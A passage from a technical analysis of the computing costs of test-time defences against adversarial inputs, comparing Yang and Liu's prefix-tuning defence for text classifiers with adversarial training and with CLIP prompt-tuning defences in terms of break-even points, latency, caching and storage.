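| Inputs to break even | 3.6 million | 7.2 million | 24 million |

Adversarial training is expensive once, while tuning costs a little on every input. The two cost the same after

$$n = \frac{T_{\text{adv}} - T_{\text{ord}} - T_{\text{ref}}}{t_{\text{tuned}} - t_{\text{plain}}}$$

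inputs, where the top line contains the one-off times and the bottom line the testing times per input. On SST-2, adversarial training adds 1,400 minutes and the reference takes 1 minute to prepare. Tuning adds 0.7 minutes over 1,821 reviews. Dividing 1,399 by 0.7/1,821 gives about 3.6 million. Because Yang and Liu round testing times to a tenth of a minute, the true figure could be anywhere from 3.2 to 4.2 million.

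The researchers call the tuning time negligible compared with adversarial training. That is true for a test set but not for a busy service, which would reach 3.6 million reviews in six weeks at one per second. The computing time is small either way, since 1,400 minutes is about one day on a single GPU.

The result also depends on how long adversarial training runs. Yang and Liu stopped it after 20 epochs instead of 100, which took 354 minutes, slightly less than ordinary training. Tuning then never saves time over adversarial training. However, clean accuracy falls to between 89.5% and 90.9%, and the classifier still has almost no defence against triggers, as is also the case after 100 epochs. The most robust combination requires both adversarial training and tuning.

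Data augmentation uses the most compute of the options. On SST-2 it takes between 47 and 285 GPU-minutes per epoch, depending on the attack, so 100 epochs with the slowest attack would take almost 20 days on one GPU.

#### Preparing the reference

Most of the 721.5 minutes of preparation for SNLI looks avoidable. Preparation needs one forward pass over the training set, and at the speed of ordinary testing, SNLI's 550,152 examples would take about 39 minutes. The same estimate gives 18 minutes for AG's News, where the measured time is 69.9 minutes, and about 1 minute for SST-2, which matches the measured time. On the larger datasets, most of the time must go to something other than running the model, possibly storing and decomposing very large matrices. With SNLI, the activations for a single layer can take up more than 2 GB.

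A developer doesn't need to store all the training examples' activations. The principal directions depend only on the mean activation and the $d \times d$ matrix $H^{\mathsf T} H$, both of which the system can accumulate one example at a time. Yang and Liu suggest a simpler option, using a random sample of the training examples. The same reference can be used against every attack, but the developer has to compute a new one if the base prefix changes.

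### The delay for a single input

The 23 milliseconds is the total extra time divided by the number of reviews, so it measures throughput. The delay for one user can be much longer. If a batch held 100 reviews, the SST-2 timings imply that it would take about 1 second without tuning and 3.3 seconds with it, and no review's result would be ready until the whole batch finished.

Processing one input at a time avoids that wait but loses the efficiency of large batches. Yang and Liu report accuracy at batch size 1 but no timings, and no one seems to have published a measurement of the delay in that setting.

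The number of passes gives a rough idea. Each update changes the prefix, which changes the activations that the loss measures, so the system has to run the model forward again before it can compute the next gradient. The steps can't run in parallel. With frozen weights, a backward pass takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass through the same layers. The loss covers only the lowest three of 24 layers, so an efficient program would stop there during tuning. Ten updates would then cost

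$$10 \times 2 \times \tfrac{3}{24} = 2.5$$

ordinary forward passes, plus one full pass for the label, or 3.5 in total. A program that ran all 24 layers forward at every update would need about 12. The measured slowdowns in batches are 3.3 times on SST-2, 5.4 on AG's News and 9.3 on SNLI, which leaves room for a faster implementation.

The number of passes does not reliably predict how much a defence slows inference. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce and colleagues counted 5 forward and 4 backward passes for the closed-loop controller and measured a slowdown of 59 times. The hedge defence, which alters the image in 20 gradient steps to raise the classifier's loss summed over all possible labels, needs 21 forward and 20 backward passes, but its slowdown was only 46 times. The delay for prefix tuning would therefore have to be measured directly.

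A frozen model can process a large batch of inputs with a separately tuned prefix for each, because the prefix is only a set of keys and values at the front of each row. If the loss is a sum of separate residual lengths, one input's gradient doesn't affect another's prefix. This would keep most of the throughput and prevent one user's input from influencing another's label, although all the inputs would still have to wait for the batch. Yang and Liu don't test this arrangement.

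#### Cached computation

Language-model services save time by storing the keys and values of text they have already processed. If every request starts with the same 1,000 tokens of instructions and continues with a 50-token message, the service processes the instructions once and then only the 50 new tokens in each request.

Tuning the prefix makes most of the stored keys and values out of date. Every later position attends to the prefix, so changing it changes the first layer's output at all of those positions. The first layer's stored keys and values remain valid because they depend only on the tokens, but those of all higher layers must be recomputed. In the example, the service would have to process 1,050 positions instead of 50, then rerun at least the lower layers after each update.

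This does little harm to Yang and Liu's classifier, because each input starts with a different review. It would do much more harm to a service with long shared instructions. The service could avoid the problem by placing the tuned vectors after the shared text, where they can't affect earlier positions, but that would be a different method from adding them to the base prefix.

### How other defences compare

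Published delays per image are available for the image-text defences that tune prompts. Wang and colleagues measured an extra 0.095 seconds per image for TAPT with prompts in the image encoder only, and about 0.166 seconds with prompts in both encoders. For TAME, the figures are 0.105 and about 0.172 seconds. TAME processes four times as many views as TAPT, but it was timed on an H200, a newer card than the A100 they used for TAPT, so the similar times don't mean the two methods need the same amount of computation.

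R-TPT took 0.58 seconds per image on the action dataset UCF101 with 64 views. Using fewer views made it faster and lowered its accuracy under PGD attack only slightly.

| Views | Seconds per image | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.58 | 41.0 |
| 32 | 0.28 | 40.8 |
| 16 | 0.20 | 40.0 |

Sheng and colleagues compare R-TPT with adversarial prompt training, which took 208 seconds and reached 39.4%. R-TPT with 64 views takes that long to process about 360 images. In *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (2026), prompt training on the same dataset took almost 23 minutes and R-TPT took 0.181 seconds per image, so the break-even point was about 7,600 images. Both break-even points are far below the millions for text. The main advantage of test-time tuning for CLIP is therefore that it needs no labelled images for the new task, rather than that it saves computing time.

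Timings from different papers come from different hardware and implementations. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* timed several defences on a single RTX 4090, with the following results in milliseconds per image.

| Method | Clean image | Attacked image |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Raising confidence in the first guess | 32.4 | 32.4 |
| TTC | 33.2 | 35.1 |
| R-TPT | 176.5 | 176.2 |
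| Hedge defence | 184.4 | 189.3 |
| Contrastive Spectral Rectification | 4.2 | 26.2 |

R-TPT is about 52 times slower than CLIP alone. The last method is fast on clean images because it does most of its work only on images that look suspicious. *Backdoor as Probe* does the same. It takes 3.56 milliseconds to check each image and another 53.94 to correct a suspicious one. Its reported average of 30.56 milliseconds implies that it corrected half of the images. If only one image in a hundred needed correction, the average would be about 4.1 milliseconds.

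Checking first could also reduce the loss of clean accuracy, since an image that passes the check keeps its original label. *Beyond False Stability* adds such a check to existing defences, including R-TPT. But an attack that passes the check goes uncorrected, and someone could slow a service down by submitting many inputs that trigger the compute-intensive correction. Yang and Liu's method could use its initial matching loss as a check with almost no extra computation, although they don't try this. The loss would not detect attacks that stay inside the reference subspace.

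Defences can also save time by avoiding backpropagation, as the PID controller for language models does. *AGC* (2026) corrects CLIP's image vectors using only forward passes, and reports running about ten times faster on attacked images than TTP, a defence that tunes at inference.

### Storage

The three projection matrices add 12 MB to the 1.9 MB base prefix. For 100 tasks, separate fine-tuned copies of the model at 725 MB each would require about 72.5 GB, while one shared model with a defended prefix for each task would require about 2.1 GB.

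The defence therefore keeps most of the saving that makes prefix-tuning attractive, but it makes each task's files about seven times as large. Much of that increase is unnecessary, because the developer could store only the $p$ principal directions for each layer. If $p$ were 100, the directions for all three layers would fit in 1.2 MB, and the mean activations for centring would add only 12 kB.

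This matters more for larger models, because a full projection matrix grows with the square of the activation length, while a prefix grows linearly. In a model with 32 layers and activations of length 4,096, a ten-position prefix would take about 10 MB at the same numerical precision, and three full matrices would take about 200 MB.

Tuning also needs more working memory than ordinary inference. Inference can discard most of a layer's intermediate results once the next layer has used them, but backpropagation needs them again. On a GPU with limited memory, this can reduce batch size and throughput.
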